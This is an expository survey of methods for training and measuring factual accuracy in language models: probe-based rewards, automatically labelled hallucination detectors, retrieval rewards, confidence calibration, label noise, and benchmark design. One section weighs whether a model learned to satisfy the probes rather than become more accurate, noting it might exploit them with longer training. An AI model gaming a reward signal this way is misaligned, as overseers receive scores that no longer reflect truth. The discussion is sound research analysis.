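### The 90-fold saving

The cost comparison covers the first 300 training steps, each with 32,768 responses to score. Gemini's web search cost $35 per thousand requests, so checking every response would have cost

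32,768 × 300 × $0.035 = $344,064.

Scoring them with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 chips at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818. That is about 90 times cheaper.

This leaves out the cost of the original labels. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice in batches of ten, which takes about a million requests, and then graded nearly 700,000 responses. At the same price per request, the labels add about $60,000, so a first training run would be only about five times cheaper than using Gemini throughout. The saving approaches 90-fold as a developer reuses the probes for more runs.

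### Whether the model learned to satisfy the probes

A model trained on a probe's score may learn to write text that scores better but is no more accurate. Several of Prasad and colleagues' measurements are evidence against this. With one response per flagged claim and nothing inserted, the share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed rose from 4% to 17% during training, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. Gemini, not the probes, graded these responses. The probes also detected about the same share of false claims from the trained model (61%) as from the original model (62%), so the model had not learned to evade detection.

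The model did not become less informative either. Without insertions, its answers still contained about 63 claims, and Gemini preferred them to the original model's answers 51% of the time. Scores on ten general benchmarks fell by two points at most.

The main weakness is that Gemini both made the labels for the probes and graded the results. If Gemini judges some kind of response too leniently, the probes learn to do the same, training encourages such responses, and Gemini's final grades improve. The highway example may be a case of this. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand but did not publish an error rate. They also accept that the model might start to exploit the probes with longer training.

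Probes were a better source of reward than the same model's written judgments. Prasad and colleagues used each method to choose among 256 responses by the untrained Gemma. The responses chosen using probes resolved 34% of the correctly flagged claims, compared with 22% for those chosen using Gemma's own ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more.

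### Detectors trained on automatic labels

The same pattern can produce a detector without any reinforcement learning. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, labelled Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about short passages. Their scheme has three parts:

- **Text matching:** an answer counts as grounded if it contains a reference answer word for word.
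- **Embedding similarity:** if there is no match, a small model turns the answer and the references into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The answer counts as grounded if the cosine similarity is at least 0.72.
- **Judge model:** Mistral-7B reads the passage, the question and the answer, and gives a separate verdict.

Some of the questions have no answer in the passage. For these, the matching rule checks for phrases such as "not stated" and labels any specific answer a hallucination.

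The scheme needs no new human labels, but it relies on existing reference answers written by people. Text matching can also miss errors, because an answer that contains the right name passes even if everything else in it is false. In the main experiments, the probes learned only from the judge's verdicts, so the results do not show whether combining the three signals helps.

On 5,000 test answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.858 and an accuracy of 80.4%. Its F1 was 0.664. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations) with recall (the share of hallucinations that the probe flags):

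F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The probe added less than seven milliseconds to the four seconds that Llama took to write an answer. The test labels were also automatic, so these scores measure agreement with the labelling scheme and only indirectly measure truth.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used automatic labels to train a detector that works on single tokens. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. The detector uses information about which experts are active and how much they disagree, along with more common internal signals. GLM-5.1, a large language model, produced the labels by comparing answers with reference evidence and marking the false passages.

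The detector's average AUROC reached 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for tokens, so finding the false words is much harder than recognising that an answer contains some. The detector was trained on questions from 2024 and 2025 but also worked on questions from the first half of 2026, so it had not just memorised the training answers. GLM-5.1 labelled both the training and test answers, and Fonseca and colleagues describe their comparison with human labels as small.

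### Rewards from retrieved text

A developer with a larger budget can use the expensive checker throughout training. FactTune's retrieval version checked claims against Wikipedia to build its training pairs, and later methods check new answers during reinforcement learning.

One such method uses VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one and has a model judge whether the evidence supports it. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number expected of a good answer, and is capped at 1. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall. If an answer has 30 claims, 24 of them supported, and K is 40, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.6 and its score is 0.69.

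The stricter binary retrieval-augmented reward gives an answer 1 if the check against retrieved text finds no error, and 0 otherwise. This removes any incentive to hide a few errors among many true claims, but it strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims gets the reward 40% of the time and one with 60 claims only 16%. "I don't know" contains no error, so it can receive the full reward unless another rule prevents this.

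In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran both methods and compared them with their own, which trains a model to label the reliability of its reasoning. The table gives average VeriScores, multiplied by 100, on five sets of long-answer questions.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
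| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 |
| Binary reward | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Both retrieval rewards raised Llama's score by more than six points but did little for the Qwen models. The abstention method scored worst because a refusal contains no supported claims and so gets zero, however many errors it avoids.

Luo and colleagues' method runs the checker before training. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and the method labels a step "reliable" if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening anything based on unreliable steps. The model trains on the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer, so it learns to judge its own steps as it writes. In a sample of 1,000 training answers, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 68% to 80%.

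After training, the Qwen models' final answers were 56% to 63% shorter. An answer can lose useful detail and still get a higher VeriScore result, because recall stops rising once the answer has K supported claims. With K = 20, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.89. Cutting it to 20 supported claims out of 22 raises the score to 0.95 but removes half of the supported claims.

### Training confidence claim by claim

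A developer can have the model attach a confidence to each claim and decide later which to keep, instead of removing doubtful claims during training. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this with a method called CURE. The model reasons about the question, lists its claims and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. The system drops claims below a chosen threshold and writes the answer from the rest.

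The confidence training uses VeriScore labels. Using the list of claims, a larger Llama model raises the confidence of supported claims and lowers that of unsupported ones. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version. Because both versions make the same claims, the model can improve only by adjusting its confidence.

Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

Σ (z − 0.6),

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. A correct claim gains 0.4 points and a wrong one loses 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. The reward does not apply to the confidence numbers, which keeps this stage from undoing the earlier training.

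Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence together. Accuracy rose almost as much, but about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As the model made fewer errors, high confidence became correct for most claims, and the few remaining errors did little to penalize it. Reinforcement learning also compares whole responses that make different claims, so differences in accuracy obscured differences in calibration.

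With separate stages, the share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. An earlier method that rewarded precision, detail and relevance together reached 79.4% and 47.1%. The comparison is inexact because VeriScore graded CURE's own list of claims but extracted the claims from the other models' answers. On another benchmark, which lists the facts a good answer should contain, Liu and Wang report that CURE's recall stayed competitive with the original model's. Raising the confidence threshold makes answers more accurate, but they omit more of these facts.

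The confidence scores were only moderately good at separating right claims from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.68 on all three main benchmarks. The original model's token probabilities did clearly worse on FactBench, at 0.54, but slightly better on biographies, at 0.69. Most of the accuracy gain on biographies must therefore have come from making better claims, or fewer doubtful ones, rather than from better calibration.

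### Errors in the labels

All of these methods inherit mistakes from their labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are on TRIVIA+, a set of answers to questions about supplied documents. A commercial language model used as a judge agreed with the final human labels on 74.9% of the answers, so about a quarter of its labels were wrong.

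A detector can still learn from labels this poor if the errors are random. Suppose a checker reverses a quarter of its labels by chance. Answers of a kind that is wrong 90% of the time will get the label "wrong" in

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

of cases. Answers of a kind that is wrong 10% of the time will get it in 30% of cases. The gap has shrunk from 80 points to 40, so the detector needs about four times as much data to learn it equally well, but it still ranks the two kinds correctly.

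Systematic errors in the labels do not average out as the training set grows. If a checker accepts every legal citation, a detector trained on its labels learns to accept them too, and more data only makes it more confident. Checking twice, as Prasad and colleagues did, has the same limitation. If each check independently errs 10% of the time, both agree on a wrong label at most 1% of the time. But if a misleading web page caused the first error, it will probably cause the second as well.

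The experiments on TRIVIA+ do not show this difference clearly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector on several versions of the training labels and tested it on human labels:

| Training labels | Share wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Treated as correct | 0.663 |
| Judge model | About 25% | 0.643 |
| One or more dissenting annotators | 15% | 0.638 |
| Dissenting labels picked at random | 15% | 0.632 |
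| Random reversals | 15% | 0.631 |

Every kind of error lowered F1 by two or three points. These results do not support the claim in Chen and colleagues' introduction that errors tied to particular answers do more harm than random ones. Even the detector trained on human labels was weak, which left little room for any difference to appear. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with corrupted labels in mathematics showed the difference more clearly.

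Label errors had a much larger effect on testing. A detector that used nearly the same prompt as the judge, plus three examples, had an F1 of 0.692 on human labels and 0.929 on the judge's labels. The second score was higher because the detector made the same mistakes as the judge. This casts doubt on high scores for any detector whose training and test labels come from the same judge, as in Fonseca and colleagues' experiments.

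### Learning from a weaker teacher

The strong checkers above teach smaller models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the reverse, as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which is far weaker. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

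(student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's labels 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the first student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

GPT-4 consistently did better than its teacher. On standard language tasks, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when trained with an extra loss term that favored its own confident answers over the teacher's labels. The gains were much smaller when the student models learned to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

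A strong student can correct a teacher's mistakes only if it already represents the right answer and the mistakes are hard to imitate. Either condition may fail for hallucinations. A student that never learned what PGGB stands for cannot recover it from wrong labels, and a common misconception is easy to imitate. The extra loss term could also make a self-consistent error worse, because it rewards the student for keeping a confident answer.

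Labeling mistakes can limit what a model learns even when the labels come from a strong model. In Wen and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiment, training on GPT-4o's labels worked clearly worse than training on correct ones.

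## Judging factuality when the truth is unknown

Collin Burns and colleagues could measure how much of the gap GPT-4 recovered only because they also had the correct labels. Nearly every result on label-free training also depends on truth labels, because researchers need them for the final test. Many researchers use some of these labels earlier too, to choose settings for methods they call unsupervised.

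| Decision | Method | How truth labels came in |
|---|---|---|
| Which end of a probe means "true" | Contrast-consistent search | Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored higher on the test set |
| Which layer to read | HaloScope | Du and colleagues compared layers on 100 labelled examples |
| Where a detector's cut-off lies | SelfCheckGPT | Chen and colleagues picked the cut-off with the highest F1, which takes labelled answers to compute |
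| When to abstain | Fine-tuning on semantic entropy | Tjandra and colleagues compared nine thresholds on labelled questions |
| Which answers must share a label | ICM on TruthfulQA | The consistency rule used the benchmark's correct labels |
| When to stop training | Majority-vote rewards | He and colleagues located the collapse by comparing rewards with an answer key |
| How well the method worked | All of them | Researchers scored the results on labelled test questions |

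The ICM entry is the most serious because the labels there helped to produce the training data. The other choices need very different numbers of labels. A few labels are enough to tell which end of a probe corresponds to true claims. If a probe sorts claims with 80% accuracy and a person checks nine of them, the majority gives the right direction 98% of the time. Choosing a layer takes many more labels because the candidates differ less. On 100 labelled answers, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so a layer that is really two points better than its neighbour can easily look worse.

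### How a method can fail unnoticed

A developer without labels can track only quantities such as the loss, the reward or the share of answers that agree. None of these measures whether the answers are true, so they can look equally good whether the method works or fails.

Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, and a detector withholds the 200 most suspicious. A working detector might catch 70 of the false answers, leaving 30 among the 800 that users receive, an error rate of 3.8%. If the developer has mistaken which end of the probe's scale indicates falsehood, the detector withholds the 200 least suspicious answers instead. It might then catch only five false ones, for an error rate of 11.9%, compared with 10% with no detector. The developer can't distinguish the two cases by counting answers, because both have 200 withheld and 800 delivered.

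Anyone reading the output without labels would notice the very short or repetitive answers that some certainty rewards produced, but could easily miss the slow loss of accuracy under majority voting.

User complaints do not fill the gap, because they concentrate on errors that users can recognise. Someone who asks what PGGB stands for usually cannot tell that "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is wrong, so obscure subjects, where models hallucinate most, produce few complaints. A successful test on one kind of data is also limited evidence about another, since in the stress tests of elicitation, the feature that a probe tracked depended on the data.

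### What researchers count as a hallucination

Two studies with perfect labels can report different hallucination rates for the same answers if they define hallucination differently. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% counted any factual error as a hallucination, and 35% counted only confident or plausible errors. Another 21% used the term for text that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% for text that contradicted itself. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks.

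The audit also found that 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge. About three-quarters of those papers did not test whether a different phrasing or sampling setting would remove the error. The audit selected papers by title, which left out work such as FactTune and contrast-consistent search, so the percentages do not describe the whole field.

Kim and colleagues then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Nineteen said that one important way to classify errors is by the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has.

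To classify errors along these lines, Kim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, combining 30 paraphrases with three instructions and five sampling settings. A second version of the test added a fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The table gives the share of wrong answers in each category.

| Category | What happens across the variants | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
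|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one answer is correct | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | Every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No answer is correct and at least one expresses doubt | 2% | 32% |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

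A single extra instruction moved most confabulations into the category of expressed uncertainty. This is encouraging for abstention because the models could often express doubt when prompted. However, the categories can hide hallucinations because they apply to questions rather than answers. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt under just one variant, even if its answer to the original question was confident and false, which Kim and colleagues define as a hallucination.

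This affects one of Kim and colleagues' main conclusions. They re-evaluated 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions in the expressed-uncertainty category, which Kim and colleagues treat as a failure. But the detectors were given only the original question, so a high score was correct if the original answer was a confident error.

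The table gives their averages for methods that rely on uncertainty.

| Result | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, without the invitation | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| Errors missed, with the invitation | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, without the invitation | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with the invitation | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

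The difference in correction is convincing because it is more than 25 points, while individual methods varied by only five to nine points around these averages for semantic illusions and confabulations. The difference in detection is much less certain. There was almost no difference without the invitation. With it, the standard deviation across methods was 34 points for confabulations, and only 4% of errors were still confabulations.

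Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while methods without it corrected almost none. Signals from a model's internal state detected confabulations better than the other uncertainty signals. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that probes outperformed semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, although confabulations differ from those errors because the model may give a different wrong answer every time.

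### Lucky guesses

Kim and colleagues' test needs an answer key, and even with one, a single correct answer among many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a one-in-365 chance each time. If its guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 is right is

1 − (364/365)³⁰ = 8%.

Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings make 450 combinations. With that many independent guesses, the chance of getting a birthday right at least once rises to 71%. A model's answers to the same question are not independent, so the true figure is lower. But many questions have far fewer plausible answers than a birthday does. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, and a model guessing the month of an event would be right at least once in ten attempts 58% of the time.

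In Kim and colleagues' data, for half of Llama's semantic illusions, the model answered correctly on no more than 13% of the paraphrases, or about four in 30. The median for Gemma was 17%. A model that picked at random from seven plausible names would do about as well. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases contained no hints, but the correct answers could still have been lucky guesses.

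A stricter rule would help with some questions. If the test required at least three correct answers out of 30, a model with a 1% chance per guess would pass 0.3% of the time, but one with a 10% chance would still pass 59% of the time. A better control would be to pick a wrong answer of the same type, such as another plausible date, and count how often the model gives it. If the model gives the wrong date as often as the right one, its correct answers are no evidence that it knows the date.

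The category can still be useful in practice. If a model has some chance of producing the correct answer, a verifier can in principle pick that answer out of a large sample. But a developer who cannot verify answers gains little from a correct answer that appears in four of 30 attempts.

### How the grader changes the ranking

A cheap way to build a labelled test set is to have a model write false answers on purpose, as the widely used benchmark HaluEval does. Chen and colleagues found that such tests are misleadingly easy. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two benchmarks of errors that models had made in normal use.

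One of these is TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built. Each of its 3,224 samples has a question, a supporting text and an answer from one of three models: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B or a commercial model that they leave unnamed for legal reasons. The supporting texts average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, several times longer than in earlier benchmarks of this kind.

Annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported by the text, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it or supplementary. An answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence in it is contradicted or not mentioned. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination, but this is not a natural rate, because Chen and colleagues chose questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer.

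After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore had two people judge each sample in the first round of labelling, and added up to four more when those two disagreed. In the second round of labelling, the researchers dropped the weakest annotators and collected three labels per sample.

Detectors also did worse on longer texts. A judge model's F1 fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on texts over 5,000, and SelfCheckGPT's fell from 0.74 to 0.51. A test with only short texts would have made SelfCheckGPT look better than the judge, although it was much worse on long ones.

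Replacing the human labels can also change how detectors rank. The table compares five detectors' F1 scores on the same answers under three sets of test labels.

| Detector | Human labels | Judge model's labels | Human labels, 15% reversed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.694 | – | 0.609 |
| Judge model with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
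| Judge model with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

SelfCheckGPT scored slightly higher than the judge with an optimised prompt on human labels, but 0.15 lower on the judge model's labels. A researcher who had only the judge model's labels would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion, because the winning detector makes the same mistakes as the judge model. Random errors also changed the order, putting the fine-tuned detector first, but they narrowed the range of scores to 0.013, so the order means little.

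A detector's ranking can depend heavily on the benchmark. SelfCheckGPT had the highest F1 of the detectors tested on Dolly, a small set of answers to web searches, and the lowest on RAGTruth, a larger set of the same kind. Its published scores on RAGTruth imply that it flagged more than three-quarters of the answers, although fewer than a fifth contained a hallucination.

To limit this kind of bias, Artificial Analysis divides the grading in its test of long business projects among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This should reduce the bias from graders scoring their own model family higher, but it does not remove errors that all three graders share.

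### Agreement as a substitute for truth

Comparing two models' judgments gives a lower bound on their average error rate without any labels. If the models disagree about whether a claim is true, exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that disagree on 12% of claims must have error rates that add up to at least 12%, or an average of at least 6%. The comparison gives no upper bound, since both models could be wrong on every claim on which they agree.

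Three models can provide an actual estimate if their errors are independent. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the first two models, and a₁₂ the share of claims on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂,

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves only the first model's error rate:

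(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2a₂₃ − 1).

If every pair of models agrees on 68% of claims, the right-hand side is 0.36. If the models do better than chance, 1 − 2e₁ is 0.6, so the error rate is 20%.

Real models make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 on false claims between models from different families. If three models each have a true error rate of 20% and all their errors are correlated to that degree, every pair agrees on 76% of claims, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. The formula then gives an error rate of 14%. The models look more accurate than they are because they make some of the same mistakes, and we cannot detect this from the agreement data alone.

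Peer prediction is a technique from economics for rewarding honest reports that nobody can check. A simple version scores two models by

agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims.

The second term removes the reward for giving the same verdict every time. Two models that accept every claim always agree, whether their verdicts are on the same claim or on unrelated claims, so they score zero. Suppose instead that half of the claims are true, and that each model judges them with 90% accuracy and makes independent errors. The models agree on 82% of the claims, and one model's verdict on a claim matches the other's verdict on an unrelated claim 50% of the time, so their score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

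Peer prediction helps against lazy agreement but gives no protection when both models follow the same irrelevant feature. If both models sort political claims perfectly by whether they are left-wing or right-wing, and the two kinds are equally common, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the score of the two models that were judging truth. Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods did track political leaning on PolitiFact statements.

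### Questions that resolve later

A test can use questions that have no answer yet, such as which party will win an election next month. The result later provides the label without extra work, and no model can have memorised it. If the model states a probability, the usual score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

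Forecasting questions measure calibration about the future, which may differ from calibration about recalled facts. A model could express appropriate uncertainty about elections and still confidently give a false expansion of the acronym PGGB. Questions about events after a model's training cut-off are closer to the problem. A model that cannot search should usually abstain on these, so they test whether it does so when it lacks the facts. However, they cover only one easily recognised kind of missing fact and leave obscure facts from before the cut-off untested.

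### The precision of a small audit

A developer can also pay people to check a random sample of claims. The sample has to be random, because claims that users report or that a detector flags are not typical. If the checkers find 10 errors in 200 claims, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, which suits small percentages, runs from 2.7% to 9.0%.

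This is precise enough to reject a claim that errors are below 1%, or to discover that a detector works backwards, but not to compare two good models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, a developer needs to check about 900 claims from each version. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 from each. At five minutes per claim, checking the original 200 takes about 17 hours, and the last comparison takes more than 1,100.

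Claims from the same answer add less information than claims from different answers, because one misunderstanding can cause several errors. If the sample has ten claims from each of 20 answers, and the errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is

200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 105.

Taking one claim from each of 200 answers avoids this loss at little extra cost.

Mistakes by the checkers do more damage when errors are rare. Suppose that a checker is right 95% of the time about both true and false claims. If 5% of claims are false, the checker will mark

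0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of them as false, nearly twice the real rate. At the 77% accuracy of a single TRIVIA+ annotator, the figure would be 26%. A second opinion on every claim marked false is a good use of money here, because it removes most of the false alarms and concerns only a small part of the sample.

Adding a judge model to the audit makes the estimate more precise only if the judge is very accurate. The developer runs the judge on every claim, compares its labels with the human labels on the 200 audited claims, and adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference. If the judge and the humans disagree on a share d of claims, the standard error of the adjusted rate is about √(d ÷ 200). When d is 1%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, half that of the human sample alone. When d is 5%, there is no gain in precision. When d is 25%, about the judge's error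 rate on TRIVIA+, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the developer would do better to use the human sample alone.

### Hallucination rates of released models

The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, gives five partial answers and declines 25 has a rate of 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. A second model that gets 90 right and six wrong and declines four has a rate of 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, although it makes fewer errors and gets many more questions right. The net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is 50 for the first model and 84 for the second.

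Artificial Analysis currently lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each on certain reasoning settings. Claude Fable 5.2's published scores are rounded, so its rate can only be placed between 51% and 63%.

With a rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon gives at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 12 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Carbon at this setting also gets at most about 66 questions right, compared with Claude's 79, because every net score outside the top three is 64 or lower. Users may prefer Claude if they can check the answers and Gemini if they can't.

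Models have improved greatly on this benchmark in a year. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best net score is now 67, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private portions of its 3,000 questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so models do not seem to have gained much from memorising the public ones.

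Artificial Analysis's overall ranking can penalise a model for learning a correct answer, because it gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 learns the answer to one that it used to decline. It now has 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. It gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination, so its overall score falls. The net score and a simple count of wrong answers do not have this flaw.

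AA-Omniscience uses short questions, whereas *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers in conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each of the 950 conversations starts with a fixed question, and another model then writes two follow-up questions. The tested models have to cite sources for their claims. In the three subjects other than programming, an automatic checker takes five claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads it. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it.

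One example cites a real paper for the claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Such errors were much more common than invented sources. Web search reduced the number of bad references but did not ensure that sources supported the claims.

Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hallucinated at a rate of about 30%. Both models have since had successors, so this figure does not describe the current state of the art. It also counts true claims with the wrong citation as hallucinations, so it is not comparable to a rate of false statements. Random error is small because the rate is based on 11,250 sampled claims per model across the three subjects. The automatic checker may misread sources, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

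Fan and colleagues also found that between 3% and 20% of incorrect references came up again in later turns of a conversation, because the model treated its earlier mistakes as established. Models usually declined to discuss completely made-up things but invented details about real but obscure ones. A test that uses only fictitious names would therefore overestimate how well a model abstains.

Some newer tests score finished work instead of single claims. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey gives a task no credit if the document contains a material hallucination. This reflects the harm an invented precedent does in a real legal brief better than averaging over claims would.

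### Which training methods deserve the credit

None of these scores shows what made a model more truthful. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, cost, token use and release date, and the size of models with downloadable weights. It does not publish the data or rewards that developers used in training. A lower hallucination rate could come from human labels, automatic checks, an intrinsic reward or a change in how readily the model abstains.

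Model size is another explanation. Fan and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in GPT-5 than in GPT-5 mini, and fewer in GPT-5 mini than in GPT-5 nano. When Grok 4 led on accuracy in 2025, Artificial Analysis suggested that its three trillion parameters and the amount of computation used in pretraining might be the reason. Longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models on HalluHard but not DeepSeek's, and it can add errors by making answers longer.

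To credit a label-free method with an improvement, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in that method and grade both against the same truth labels. The experiments that have done this for factual answers mostly used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Wen and colleagues' experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet did not measure factual accuracy. The improvement in released models is therefore not evidence for or against training without labels.
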